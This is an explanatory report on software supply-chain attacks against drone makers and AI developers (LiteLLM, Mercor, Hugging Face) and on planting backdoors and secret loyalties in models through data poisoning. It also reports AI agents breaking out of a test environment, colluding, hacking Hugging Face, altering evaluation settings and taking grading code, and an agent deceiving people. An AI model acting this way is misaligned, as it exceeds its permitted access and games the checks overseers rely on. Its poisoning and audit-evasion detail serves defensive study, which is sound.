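The German army grounded its own drones, and the "1001" developers told their service centres to stop work. When an attacker might have altered an armed machine's software, its owners have to treat it as unsafe until they have checked it. An attacker who only wants drones out of the air for a week may not need working malware. Getting caught in the update server at the right time could be enough. A force that keeps flying to avoid being manipulated in this way risks using drones whose software has been altered.

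On 24 July 2026, an attacker took control of the settings that direct browsers to the servers for cubepilot.org, the website of CubePilot, an Australian company that makes flight controllers and navigation equipment for drones. The attack did not require breaking into the update server. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that the attacker also obtained valid certificates for the site's subdomains. Visitors could land on the attacker's servers while their browsers showed a normal secure connection.

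CubePilot regained control the same day, revoked the certificates and told customers not to install firmware they had downloaded on 24 or 25 July. At the end of the month it was still checking the files and had not confirmed any tampering. The certificates proved only that a visitor had reached whoever controlled the domain. A separate signature on the firmware, checked by the flight controller with a key already installed on it, would have protected customers even if they downloaded from the false site.

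In June 2026, Handala, a hacker group linked to Iran, said it had seen every image from certain drones used by the FBI for months. According to AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones*, the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, disputed that the published footage came from hacked drones. Even if Handala did see the images, that does not mean it could control where the drones flew.

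### From disabling to commanding

The Viasat attackers had to get the modems to execute their commands before they could disable them, so disabling a fleet through its updates can seem close to commanding it.

None of the attackers described here is known to have taken lasting command of an armed fleet. Shakirov says the "1001" intruders did not seize hundreds or thousands of drones, and the reports on Quantum Systems and CubePilot do not describe any such takeover. Paulus also found no case up to 2025. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that this has never happened, because an attacker who controlled a fleet would try to hide it. But it does suggest that, besides delivering an update, an attacker needs working replacement software, knowledge of the hardware, continued contact with the machines, concealment, and owners who cannot fall back on manual control.

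Writing software that keeps a drone flying is much harder than wiping a modem, but "1001" shows that outsiders can do it for a popular commercial drone. Without help from DJI, its developers produced firmware that flew well enough for an army to use, and they had reached version 53 by July 2025. They could test openly on their own drones and fix mistakes in the next version, whereas an attacker's first failure might reveal the plan. Still, writing such firmware seems within reach of a competent government.

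Attackers can also learn how the hardware works, since anyone can buy a Mavic 3 and an army can usually recover its enemy's crashed drones. Stolen documents can help too. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence and two hacker groups claimed to have broken into Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer, and taken design documents and source code. The Record could not verify the claim, and Gaskar acknowledged only an attempted attack. The Quantum Systems intruders may have needed less knowledge of the hardware, because they altered a program on the ground. If their malware could change flight plans, they might have redirected a drone without changing its firmware, although the operator would probably have noticed it going the wrong way.

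Staying in contact with compromised devices is more difficult. The M.E.Doc backdoor allowed it because office computers are online all day and regularly contacted the update server. The Viasat attackers cut off their own contact when they wiped the modems, and the "1001" intruders did so when they shut down the servers. Even with altered firmware in place, the "1001" intruders would have had no regular link to a drone at the front. They would have needed a transmitter within range or a built-in trigger, such as a date or a location. A trigger works without a connection, but the attacker cannot adapt it to events. If a drone were set in June to attack a certain place in August, the attacker's own troops might be there by then.

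NotPetya's makers kept their backdoor hidden for ten weeks, which would span two or three monthly updates of the drone fleet, whereas the "1001" intruders announced themselves with a message on the terminals. An attacker who wants to disable a fleet only has to stay hidden until the machines stop, but one who wants to command it has to stay hidden until the moment of use and then keep control after the owners see their drones disobeying. Command would therefore last only if the misbehaviour were too slight to notice or the owners could do nothing about it.

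In each of these cases, people had some way to respond. CrowdStrike's customers reset their computers by hand, the German army stopped flying, and the "1001" service centres disconnected their terminals. Ukrainian military intelligence itself reported that Russian pilots were switching to manual control after the attack on COS Project. Manual control works when a server fails, but it may not work when an attacker has changed the firmware, because the pilot's commands pass through the firmware to reach the motors.

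The more dependable fallback is that small drones need people on the ground between flights. A small drone lands or crashes when its battery runs out, usually in under an hour, and somebody then has to charge it and attach another weapon. An attacker could use a captured fleet for one flight, which might do terrible damage, but the owners could refuse to prepare the drones for a second. A force that charged and armed its drones at automatic stations would lose this protection, especially if the stations took their updates from the same server as the drones.

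## Attacks on the shared software and services of AI developers

The attacks on drone makers targeted firmware, servers and ground software. An attacker who wanted to change an AI model would more likely start with the software and outside companies that AI developers use to train, test and run models. Intruders compromised several of these in 2026, mostly to steal passwords and keys.

### How much software AI developers share

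Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages in 48 projects that cover every stage from raw data to a running model. They assembled this reference stack from projects that companies are known to use. Probably no company runs all 48, and the leading AI developers keep their own lists of projects private.

The count measures how many packages an attacker could target, not how many have known weaknesses. But even rare attacks become likely across so many packages. If each package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, and the chances were independent, a developer that used all 11,508 would have a 68% chance of at least one such release.

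Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing one rule in the software that collects data can alter the make-up of a dataset. An attacker may therefore not need to touch the training code. At the drone manufacturer, changing one rule could leave out all the footage of one kind of vehicle.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets a company's other software use many AI models through one connection. It passes each request on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the company's own computers, so it holds the keys to all of these services. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) calls them the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

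In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The attack went as follows:

1. Around the end of February, someone stole an access token from Trivy's code repository, where an automated process was badly configured, according to the internet company Akamai.
2. On 19 March TeamPCP used the token to plant malicious code in a version of Trivy that other projects run automatically.
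3. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy as a safety check. The altered scanner gave the group the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python components, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains.
4. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the group uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and later a second one.
5. Computers that installed either version sent passwords, access keys and cloud credentials to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

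Datadog, a monitoring company, found that the same campaign had moved through npm and two security companies before it reached LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

LiteLLM's build ran Trivy, a scanner meant to make the build safer. A scanner that runs inside a build can often read the build's secrets, so each one added is another dependency that could expose them.

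Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, repeats a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, since it runs the store and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's developers seem to have been cautious about their own figure, since they warned everyone who had installed the program before 16:00 that day.

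Neither download total is a count of victims, because automated builds may fetch the same package many times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations were exposed, but some of them may have lost nothing.

PyPI calculated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. People who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and everything it needs, were safe because the image specifies exact versions of its components. Many others got LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages they installed depended on it. Willison reports that there were 2,337 such packages and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

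A programming error exposed the attack. According to the security company Trend Micro, the malware started endless copies of itself and crashed the machines it was stealing from. A fault in the attackers' code also exposed the XZ backdoor. Better-written malware would probably have stayed on PyPI for longer.

The attackers altered a software package and used it to steal secrets. LiteLLM's developers found no malicious change to their source code, and none of these accounts reports a change to an AI model.

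### What the intruders took from Mercor

The victims included Mercor, which hires engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train AI models. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. Meta was also a customer until the breach.

Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. PyPI had removed the malicious package within hours, but the removal did not revoke the credentials the package had already stolen.

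The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that Lapsus$, a criminal group, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor had not confirmed the amount when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

The AI companies had reason to worry about their secrets, because Mercor's projects can reveal what a developer wants its models to learn and how it judges their answers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its projects with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. OpenAI kept its existing projects running while it checked whether the intruder had seen its training data.

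In findings published in June, Mercor (2026) stated that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor also described the effect on customers' data as limited, because many customers work on their own platforms. Mercor gave each customer separate findings. Meta ended its work with the company.

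The attack therefore reached Mercor and probably some of its customers' data, but the public does not know whose data or how much. Mercor was negotiating with investors by July, so it had an interest in playing down the damage. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers that month, which suggests they had found nothing bad enough to make them leave.

The only known damage at Mercor is data theft, and the published findings do not report any altered training data. But an intruder who can download a project's files may also be able to change them, and a few wrong answers among thousands would be hard to notice. Stolen grading instructions would help an attacker write false answers that reviewers accept.

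### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers moved their builds into isolated environments and added stricter checks. In October an intruder got around these protections with a key that the developers had published by mistake.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is an insider account of the attack. On 27 May someone at the company put a settings file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a platform on which AI agents write proposed changes to the company's software. The staff soon noticed, replaced the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. In that time, the drone fleet would have received five monthly updates.

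The agents on the platform only needed to propose changes, but their token belonged to an owner of the company's account on GitHub, the site that stores its code, and gave complete control over every repository. The intruder also used it to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. On 21 October the intruder started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another, which satisfied the two-person rule. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

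The intruder had also changed the release pipeline to take its source code from a lookalike repository. The Hacker News shows that the two repositories' names differed by a single hyphen. The pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as LiteLLM's developers later wrote.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A token stolen from Trivy | LiteLLM's own master key |
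| How the malicious version reached PyPI | The attackers uploaded it directly | LiteLLM's pipeline built and published it |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes or about 2.5 hours, depending on the account | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious for about 2.5 hours |
| First public warning sign | Crashing computers | A report from an outside researcher |

In March, customers could have caught the attack by checking whether the package had come through LiteLLM's pipeline. In October, the malicious version had come through the pipeline, so that check would have missed it, as it would have missed the SolarWinds attack. Comparing the package with the source code in the real repository should have exposed the tampering in both March and October.

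The October malware again collected secrets. KIberblick lists cloud credentials, passwords stored in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools and the AI service keys stored in LiteLLM's database. The intruder had also looked mainly for AI service keys inside the company. A thief can use them to run expensive models at somebody else's cost, which is probably the simplest explanation of the attack.

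*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware also installed a backdoor that could load more code. This is potentially worse than theft, because someone who can run programs on a company's LiteLLM server could read the requests that pass through it, change the answers or send the requests to a different model. The company would get altered answers even though nobody had changed the model it was paying for. None of the accounts reports that the intruder did this.

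### Worms that spread through packages

TeamPCP used credentials from each victim to attack the next. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it brings in more credentials. A worm can repeat this cycle without anyone directing it.

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer's computer ran an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

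The makers of such a worm don't have to target an AI developer to reach one, because the worm may eventually infect something that the developer's staff install. LiteLLM's developers report that on 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, in a campaign researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud. The campaign included the attack on TanStack that reached two OpenAI employees' computers. One of the PyPI packages was Mistral's software for connecting to its models, and the malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package.

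According to Snyk, the malicious LiteLLM versions in March also contained a worm that spreads through Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers at once. AI developers often use Kubernetes to manage their training computers, so one employee's mistake might let a worm like this reach the machines that hold the weights.

Shai-Hulud and the attackers in May both stole secrets and altered packages. Changing Mistral's connection software did not change its models, which run on separate servers.

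### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that about 100 models there contained malicious code that could take over any computer loading them. These were a tiny fraction of the several hundred thousand models the site then hosted.

The attack works because some model file formats can store program instructions as well as weights. The attacker's target is the computer, so the model itself may give normal answers. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this kind of attack by storing only numbers and a description of them, but they do not protect against a model whose weights someone has trained to misbehave.

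The malicious uploads did not alter other users' models. A drone manufacturer could avoid most such files by downloading its starting checkpoint only from a well-known developer's page. An attacker would then have to replace the files on that page by stealing the developer's login or breaking into Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's agents as intruders

OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models left a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

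Many copies of a model can run at once, each as a separate agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be seeking information about how OpenAI would score the test.

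A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). California law defines that term broadly enough to cover almost any unauthorised instructions that copy or change information, so the allegation does not necessarily mean that the agents altered a model. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

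The suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. If a court applies the law this way, AI developers will have a strong financial reason to keep their agents out of other people's pipelines.

In a separate incident on 19 July, five agents reached OpenAI's research computers. They ran commands there, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). The known losses in the attacks on LiteLLM and Mercor were secrets and personal data, whereas these agents altered an evaluation as well as stealing a secret.

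Changing an evaluation can matter as much as changing a model. Suppose the drone manufacturer releases a model only if the model correctly identifies at least 98% of ambulances in tests. If an agent lowers that threshold to 90%, a model that scores 93% will pass. The manufacturer will sign it, and all 2,000 drones will install it, even though nobody has tampered with its weights or its signature. OpenAI has not reported that the changed settings led it to release a faulty model.

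The agents on OpenAI's computers gained access that an outside attacker would want, though there is no sign that a person had told them to tamper with the settings. They did not capture a pipeline, because they did not gain control over which models OpenAI released. Together with the agent that tried to backdoor an open-source project in AISI's test, they show that an agent can act as an intruder even when a company has given it a legitimate task.

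Agents are also attractive targets. The October attack on LiteLLM succeeded because a platform for agents held a token with far more access than the agents needed. At an AI developer, one agent might write the training code, start the run and grade the result. A careful company would give these jobs to different people so they could catch each other's mistakes. An attacker who took over that agent would bypass all of these checks at once.

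### Whether an intruder has altered a frontier model

There is no known public evidence that an intruder has altered the weights of a frontier model. In the nearest known case, xAI announced in May 2025 that an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, had made it bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. The change had bypassed the company's review, so it probably came from someone with inside access.

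No case of an attacker altering a model is known, plausibly because most of the attackers described here had little reason to try. They seem to have wanted money, and they could sell or use stolen keys immediately, while altering a model takes more work and earns nothing right away. A government that wanted hidden influence over a model for years would have more reason to alter one, and would also be much better at avoiding notice.

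Outsiders would have trouble recognising that a model had been altered. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public record of what had changed and could not go back to the earlier version. OpenAI's own updates are the obvious explanation, but a customer could not have told them apart from tampering. The developer can compare the running model with its saved copy, but this reveals tampering only if the intruder did not change the saved copy too.

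Stolen credentials could help an attacker tamper with a model's weights. If the drone manufacturer had installed LiteLLM on its training computers on the morning of 24 March 2026, the thieves might have received the login for the storage that holds its footage and checkpoints. They could then have overwritten a checkpoint in minutes, though preparing a corrupted replacement that passed the manufacturer's tests would have taken much longer.

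## Planting hidden behaviour in a model

Besides overwriting a checkpoint, an attacker could corrupt a model by changing the data or code that produces it. Some of these changes don't require a break-in.

### What an intruder could change

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes data poisoning as the main danger. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Developers pre-train large models on material from the public internet, so anyone can publish something harmful and hope that a developer collects it. Post-training data is mostly private, and changing it usually takes an insider or a stolen login. One exception is users' ratings of a model's answers, which outsiders can influence if the developer trains on them.

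Poisoning private data requires more access but is more likely to work, because an insider can see what the developer collects and how it filters the data. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly, since they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff.

Someone who controls the training computers can corrupt a model without changing the stored data. A program like SUNSPOT could swap some of that data during the run, or altered code could reward the wrong answers. An attacker could also tamper with the finished weights. Setting some of them to zero or adding random noise makes the model worse, but the developer can see the damage by comparing the model with saved checkpoints. Replacing the genuine model with a corrupted one trained elsewhere is harder to notice.

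| What the intruder changes | Access needed | Example in the drone fleet | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | None, if the developer collects public data | Pictures posted online, which the supplier of the starting checkpoint collects | The supplier may never collect them, or may filter them out |
| Post-training data | An insider, a contractor or a stolen login | Labels on last month's footage | Someone may check the labels independently |
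| Training code | Permission to change the code, or control of the training computers | A rule that decides which footage the run uses | Code review and records of changes |
| Finished weights | Permission to overwrite the stored model before signing | A replacement for June's model | The file no longer matches an earlier record of its hash |

An outsider has apparently influenced a leading model through public data at least once. Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. The evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person with no access to DeepSeek made its model easier to misuse, but did not gain control of it.

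### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, and ordinary tests usually reveal it. For example, a drone model that recognised only 90% of ambulances would fail a test that required 98%. Tests can also reveal a constant bias, such as a chatbot's always favouring one government, if testers ask enough questions on the subject.

A fixed-trigger backdoor is harder to find. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, then performs one action the attacker also chose. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works properly until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage its target.

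Suppose the manufacturer tests its model on 1,000 pictures of trucks. If the model overlooks 10% of trucks, it will miss about 100 and the testers will notice. If it overlooks only trucks with a certain symbol on the roof, and none of the pictures shows that symbol, its score will look normal.

A secret loyalty is a deliberately planted and undisclosed tendency to advance a particular person's or group's interests. Researchers call the beneficiary the principal. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, describes such loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, as opposed to carrying out something its attacker specified beforehand. For a language model that plans the drone fleet's missions, the extremes might look like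 this:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **One trigger** | When an order contains a certain phrase, the model leaves one district unwatched | From a certain date, the model helps a particular general however it can |
| **Any relevant situation** | The model always ranks one militia's trucks as the least important targets | The model looks for chances to help the general in every plan |

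The bottom right-hand corner is the most dangerous, because testers have no single trigger or fixed action to look for. It also requires the most from the model, which has to understand the general's interests, recognise opportunities and conceal what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne argue that whether the result is simple or sophisticated may depend more on the model's abilities than on the attacker's method. The same poisoning might give a weak model a crude bias and a stronger one something closer to a plan.

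No confirmed secret loyalty has come to light in a deployed model. xAI's Grok 4, a leading model, regularly consulted the views of Elon Musk, who controls the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, mentions the case. xAI said it had not intended this behaviour, so it does not fit the definition of a secret loyalty, but it suggests that a model can come to defer to one person without anyone planting the tendency.

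### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any model size, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text.

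Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the researchers' standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest model, the poisoned share works out as follows:

- Training data: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Poison: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000

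The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model was trained on. An attacker may be able to place far more. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one commonly used training dataset.

However, the planted behaviour was mild. The models wrote gibberish after a certain phrase and normally otherwise. An attacker could use this to make a model useless in some situations, but not to direct it. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls the behaviour "low-stakes" and notes that earlier researchers had found more harmful behaviour harder to plant. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into a product.

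In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, and the backdoors survived ordinary safety training. Larger models were more likely to keep them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that training the models on examples meant to expose the bad behaviour could hide it instead of removing it. But Hubinger's team planted the backdoors directly in finished models, which takes much more access than publishing documents online.

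Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the route that outsiders could use. They poisoned only the pre-training data of three small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When a task contained the trigger, the backdoor could make an agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts at each task containing the trigger, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training data.

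| Model size | Tasks in which the agent ran the attacker's command |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

After pre-training, the poisoned models' average scores on general ability tests were within one point of the clean models' scores at every model size, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

The result is serious, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could take over an agent, because a poison share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The 92.7% success rate also depended on the trigger. Another kind worked in only 10.5% of tasks on a model of the same size. In a single training run with that weaker trigger and 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command in 1.4% of tasks. Every backdoor used one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that actions adapted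 to the situation would last as well. They also have not tested models as large as the leading commercial ones.

Clean training does sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning, and it was deactivated when they then trained the model on clean preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred. When Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, it barely affected their backdoor. This may be because the first backdoor apparently made the model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data taught it to refuse, while the second involved a computer command that the preference data did not address. If so, retraining works best when the defender happens to train on the behaviour the attacker planted.

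Diluting poisoned data with clean data is not a dependable defence either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In a small model that reads handwritten digits, adding clean examples raised the rate of the planted error from 9.8% to 60.5% on test digits that contained the trigger. In one of their language-model experiments, poison that had no effect by itself worked when mixed with clean data. A reviewer who trained a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

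### Searching a finished model

The drone manufacturer probably can't inspect the data its supplier used, so it would have to look for backdoors in the finished checkpoint. IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme to develop ways of doing this. Research teams built detectors for several kinds of model, and evaluators tested the detectors on models withheld from the teams.

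*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

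The other method, trigger inversion, tries to work backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For a vision model, a detector might search for the smallest patch that makes the model mistake almost any truck for a tree. Fooling a clean model usually takes a large, conspicuous patch, but a small one may be enough if an attacker has trained the model to respond to it. Trigger inversion needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful method in the programme's tests, especially as the models grew.

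Neither method can prove that somebody attacked a model. The TrojAI teams found that models also develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that come from learning the wrong shortcut. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without access to the training pipeline. A drone model that had learned to recognise military trucks by their mud might overlook clean ones, and investigators could not easily tell whether someone had planted that flaw deliberately.

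The programme also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor. Its methods could weaken one, but defenders could not be sure they had removed it completely without damaging the model. Detectors that worked for images often failed for language, and adapting them took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

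This judgement may be slightly too pessimistic. Researchers have detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* with fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity, though nobody knows whether this would work on a model trained to resist detection. Lamerton and Roger built small models with narrow secret loyalties that were hard to find by questioning alone, but inspecting the training data did reveal the poison. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI reviewer missed poisoned training examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

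### Passing hidden behaviour to the next model

June's drone model could pick up hidden behaviour from the weights it inherits from May's model, from data that May's model produced, or from an AI agent that helped to train it.

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher that favoured a particular animal generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed any mention of the animal, but a student trained on the lists still came to favour it.

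Cloud's team found that the transfer worked when the teacher and student started from the same weights, and it seemed this might be necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested other combinations of small language models. They counted the students whose preference became stronger than that of every comparison student. The comparison students were trained on lists from a model without the preference.

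| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (a different internal design) | 14% | 2.5 points |

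Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without them.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. In that study, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, but their results also depended heavily on the settings. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, a method developers increasingly use. A liking for an animal is far simpler than a plan to help a general without getting caught, and it is unknown whether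 anything so complex could pass between models through subliminal learning.

The drone manufacturer could create favourable conditions by accident. If it built every monthly model from the same supplier's checkpoint and used May's model to label the footage for June's, the teacher and student would share their starting weights. The experiments with animals used language models, so a vision model might behave differently. But hidden behaviour could also pass to June's model through wrong labels. If some of the footage showed trucks with the attacker's symbol, May's model would label them wrongly and June's model would learn the mistake. People who labelled a random sample themselves would catch this only if the sample contained the symbol.

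Banerjee worries most about AI agents that run the training. An agent in charge of a training run could plant its own loyalty in the next model, and that model could do the same to its successor. Thompson's compiler had to recognise particular source code, but an agent might be able to adapt when its successor's design changed. Banerjee and Aarne add that this could happen without a human attacker, if a model developed goals of its own and tried to preserve them. The OpenAI agents that changed evaluation settings in July 2026 already had some of the access needed to do this, although there is no sign that they tried to influence a successor.

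### What favours the defenders

An attacker who publishes poisoned documents has little control over whether the developer collects them, whether they survive filtering, or what the model learns from them. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. Discussing the 250 documents, Anthropic similarly argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their material into the dataset, not producing enough of it. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. These are good reasons to doubt that an outsider could plant a precise loyalty. They apply less to simple backdoors, since an attacker loses little by failing and can try again with the next model.

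The case for relying on later training is weaker, because experiments by Hu and colleagues show that clean training can leave a backdoor almost untouched. In Banerjee's example, an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three more months of legitimate training, and probably further updates after release, but these may not remove it.

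How long a backdoor lasts in the drone fleet depends largely on where each month's training starts. If the manufacturer returns to the supplier's checkpoint every month, a backdoor in that checkpoint goes through only one round of clean training before each release, even after two years. If each model continues from the previous one, clean training accumulates and may slowly weaken the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with continued pre-training. But a backdoor planted in March could then last into April and beyond, whereas restarting from a clean checkpoint would have removed it.

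Saved checkpoints can expose damaged or substituted weights, provided the intruder could not change the records too. They are much less useful against poisoned data, because the model learns the hidden behaviour during an apparently normal training run. A developer could use them to return to a point before the poisoning, but only after discovering the attack and working out when it began.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone else, but that later models might have them. In May 2026 Banerjee set out three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe: the attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to act on it. He thought models had met the first condition or nearly had. He expected the third to hold once AI could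 carry out AI research by itself, persuade people better than any human, or control physical machines on a large scale.

Later events have undermined this reassurance. Within two months of the essay, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an agent in AISI's test tried to backdoor an open-source project that same summer. Neither incident involved loyalty to a hidden principal, and people discovered both. But in both cases agents pursued a goal over many steps, and in AISI's case the agent also deceived people.

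Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning goals that a model develops without anyone intending them. He gives five reasons:

- If defenders can reproduce the attacker's training procedure, they may learn what traces it leaves.
- The attacker will probably use an AI researcher to do the work, so a company can look for suspicious instructions in its employees' conversations with AI.
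- One attacker is unlikely to corrupt every developer's models, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Once a company has identified an attacker and shut them out, it can retrain with more confidence.
- There are few plausible principals. Banerjee estimates about 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training systems.

The third reason seems the most useful for the drone force, because the force can buy a second model without knowing what is wrong with the first. But the two models must be independent. If both suppliers started from the same checkpoint, both models could contain the same backdoor.

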